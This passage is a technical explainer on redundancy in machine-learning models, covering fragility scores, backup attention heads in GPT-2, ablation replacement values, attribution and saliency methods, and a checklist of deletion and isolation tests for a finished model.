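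Cenacchi and colleagues tested nine kinds of model on seven datasets. They called a prediction brittle if the model was at least 90% confident and random masking, dropout or noise either changed the answer or halved the margin. The fragility score identified these predictions with an AUC of 0.915. The best score based on the model's confidence reached 0.510, close to chance, and an attribution method based on Shapley values reached 0.718 in a separate comparison. Reviewing the 20% of predictions with the highest fragility scores would catch about nine in ten brittle ones (the paper gives both 88.9% and 91.4%), compared with at most 37.4% for the confidence-based scores.

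Part of this advantage is expected, because the researchers disturbed the same groups of evidence both to calculate the score and to decide which predictions were brittle. A harder test used the patterns of missing and unknown values already in the data. The AUC fell to 0.827, still well above the Shapley-based method's 0.696.

The ranking in step 2 is the weak point for redundant models because it deletes only one group at a time. If the same income appears in two fields, deleting either one changes nothing, so both fall to the bottom of the ranking. The certificate may then report that many groups would have to fail to change the answer, when losing those two would be enough. Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can understate fragility when groups are redundant. They compared it with an exhaustive search on 2,048 predictions. The flip budget was right in 86.9% of cases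 and too high in 9.2%. (These two figures should add up to 100%, since no path can need fewer groups than the true minimum.) In 2.9% of cases, the method missed a pair of groups that would have changed the answer. A model trained to spread its reliance probably contains more such pairs, so a developer should add joint deletions to the certificate.

The same study shows why models trained for robustness still need testing. Cenacchi and colleagues trained a neural network to keep its predictions stable when they weakened a few groups of evidence. The trained network's average collapse was lower than the ordinary network's on two datasets and slightly higher on the other five.

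### Backup components inside a network

Researchers can also delete components inside a network, but redundancy creates the same blind spot there. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would break it. The bottle would still break if either rock were removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. This is called overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Some components of neural networks behave like Billy's rock in this second case, doing little until another component fails and then taking over its work, which researchers call self-repair.

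Mueller suggests finding backups by deleting the components researchers have already identified and repeating the search. Overdetermination is harder to detect because single deletions provide no starting point. Mueller also recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, which is the internal counterpart of an isolation test. By 2024, researchers had found backups in large language models but, Mueller noted, had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination there. Several causes usually add up, so deleting any one of them has some effect.

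Conditional co-ablation finds backups by measurement. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, so the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name, but deleting all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 on the logit scale, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

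For every other head, the method calculates

growth = size of the head's effect with the main heads deleted − size of its effect with them intact.

In the two-cue table, if either cue suffices, the effect of deleting B rises from 0 when A is present to 1 when A is deleted, so the growth is 1. If the model needs both cues, the effect falls from 1 to 0, so the growth is −1. In these simple cases, growth is the interaction term with its sign reversed.

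Earlier research had identified the eight backups, so Gong and colleagues could check their ranking of the 141 remaining heads. The ranking distinguished the backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.665, and the best one that measured effects only after the deletion reached 0.767. When the researchers deleted other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on deleting the right heads first. To check that the top eight heads in the ranking did the repair, they deleted the main heads and held these eight at their original outputs. This lowered the preference for "Mary" by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

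The evidence beyond this well-studied example is weaker. Growth and measured repair were positively related in 11 of 12 tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The analyst also has to supply the main components, so the method cannot begin when components are so redundant that deleting any one of them has no effect. In their work on OR gates, Chen and colleagues recovered redundant paths by both corrupting components in a normal run and restoring components in a corrupted one.

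### How the replacement value changes the result

The result of a deletion also depends on what replaces the deleted part. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the margin of the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so setting them to zero put the network in a state it did not normally reach. The network needed that constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

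A black rectangle on an X-ray or a sensor reading of zero can mislead in the same way. It is safer to replace the cue with its value from another real case. A result that holds under both kinds of replacement is more convincing.

Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on two-step questions. The answer to one question was "Scar", and its first step was to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the neurons' values from the first-step question made the models answer "Simba" instead. This kind of intervention changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

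This is redundancy in the ways to change an answer, not in the ways to reach it. If changing either of two groups is enough to overturn "Scar", that answer depends on both groups being intact, as in the "both cues needed" column. To show that there are redundant ways to reach an answer, a developer has to show that either group can preserve it when the other is disrupted.

### Redundant circuits and redundant cues

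A model can have backup components without using redundant cues. The backup heads in GPT-2 use the same names in the same sentence as the main heads, so they protect the model from damage to the network but not from a misleading sentence. A pneumothorax network could have two circuits that detect the chest drain. It would still work if either circuit were deleted, but it would fail on untreated patients, who have no drain.

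A model's reliance is spread only if its circuits depend on different, redundant cues rather than on the same one. To check this, a developer can delete one cue from the input and measure how much each circuit still contributes to the answer. If covering the drain in a chest X-ray stops both circuits from contributing, they depend on the same cue. If covering the lung edge stops one circuit while the other still supports the answer, they depend on different cues.

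Two redundant cues can also pass through one shared circuit. Deleting that circuit would disable both cues, even though the model could still give the same answer with either one removed from the input. Such a model still meets the aim, because changes in the input are a much more common problem than damage to the network. Input tests should therefore take precedence when their results on redundancy differ from those of internal tests.

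### What redundancy does to auditing

Redundancy lets an auditor read each cue separately and treat disagreement as a warning, but it also makes it harder to tell which cue produced the answer. Shapley values divide credit among cues that can replace one another, so if ten fields contain the same decisive information, each gets a tenth of the credit and all look unimportant. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change how important temperature seems. They report that popular attribution methods are often unstable under such changes.

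Another approach credits a cue only for what it adds to the others. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does this for the parts of a prompt with a method called RISE, which measures the information each part provides about the model's output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. If a prompt contains two exact copies of a statement, both get a score of zero.

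A score for unique contributions gives copies zero, which prevents the false impression that several sources agreed. But two independent reports that each settle the question also get zero, as they would in a deletion test. The paper's own example does not quite fit its formula. In the example, two people give the same directions to a café, and the first is supposed to get credit while the second gets almost nothing. The formula gives both zero if their statements are exact copies. The score is useful for finding repetition, but an auditor still needs isolation tests to find which cues would be enough on their own.

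Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, do not solve the problem either. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 images. They tested each on 303,768 decisions about images from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, and measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never improved the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUC for one network by 0.023. Once confidence was taken into account, concentrated heatmaps were associated slightly more often with errors at the NIH, but with correct answers in Hanoi.

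Even an accurate heatmap would not show redundancy. A drain and a lung edge both lie within the chest, and a map could highlight both whether or not either would be enough alone for the model's prediction.

### What redundancy does to correction

Redundancy can also make a bad behaviour harder to remove, because a developer has to find every route to it. If there are three routes and the developer has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all three is 73%.

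An experiment on insecure code may illustrate this. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on insecure code with labels that warned against using it. The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, up from 16.7% before fine-tuning. Enkhbayar identified four internal features that were unusually active when a model wrote such code. Holding them at zero while the model generated text left the rate at 88%, but doing so during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%.

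Enkhbayar proposes that redundant circuits compensated for the missing features during generation, whereas training changed the underlying weights, but he did not test this directly. Increasing the features' activity twofold or fivefold had no significant effect either, so the features may not have caused the behaviour. The additional fine-tuning may also have removed the behaviour by itself. Repeating it with the features left on would show whether switching them off mattered. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the study covered only code.

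The result still gives developers good reason not to assume that switching off the components that seemed responsible has corrected a model. After any correction, they should repeat the isolation tests and check whether another cue can still produce the unwanted answer.

### A checklist for a finished model

The developer should run these checks on individual predictions from every class and known subgroup, excluding predictions that match the model's default answer, and report the share that pass.

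| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete each cue | The answer stays the same | The answer depends on that cue |
| Keep each cue alone | The right answer survives | The cue cannot replace the others |
| Delete all the listed cues together | The model returns to its default answer | The answer survives, so the model uses an unlisted cue |
| Delete pairs of cues, if there are more than two | The answer survives on those that remain | The answer changes, or the pair is untested |
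| Repeat with a different replacement | The results agree | The result may come from an unrealistic removal |
| Add and remove each excluded cue | The answer stays the same | The model still uses a cue it should ignore |
| Try the explanation tool on planted cues | The tool identifies them correctly | The tool misses them, or the model did not learn the planted rule |
| Trace backup circuits to the input | They read different cues | They provide no protection if their shared cue fails |

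The developer should not count an untested pair of cues as a pass. Ten cues make 45 pairs, so if time is short, the developer should start with pairs that can fail from a common cause. For the pneumothorax model, one such pair is the lung edge and the missing lung markings, since one bad exposure can hide both. If the model also receives the doctor's notes, deleting both signs from the image shows whether it can still make the diagnosis from the weak breath sounds described in the notes.
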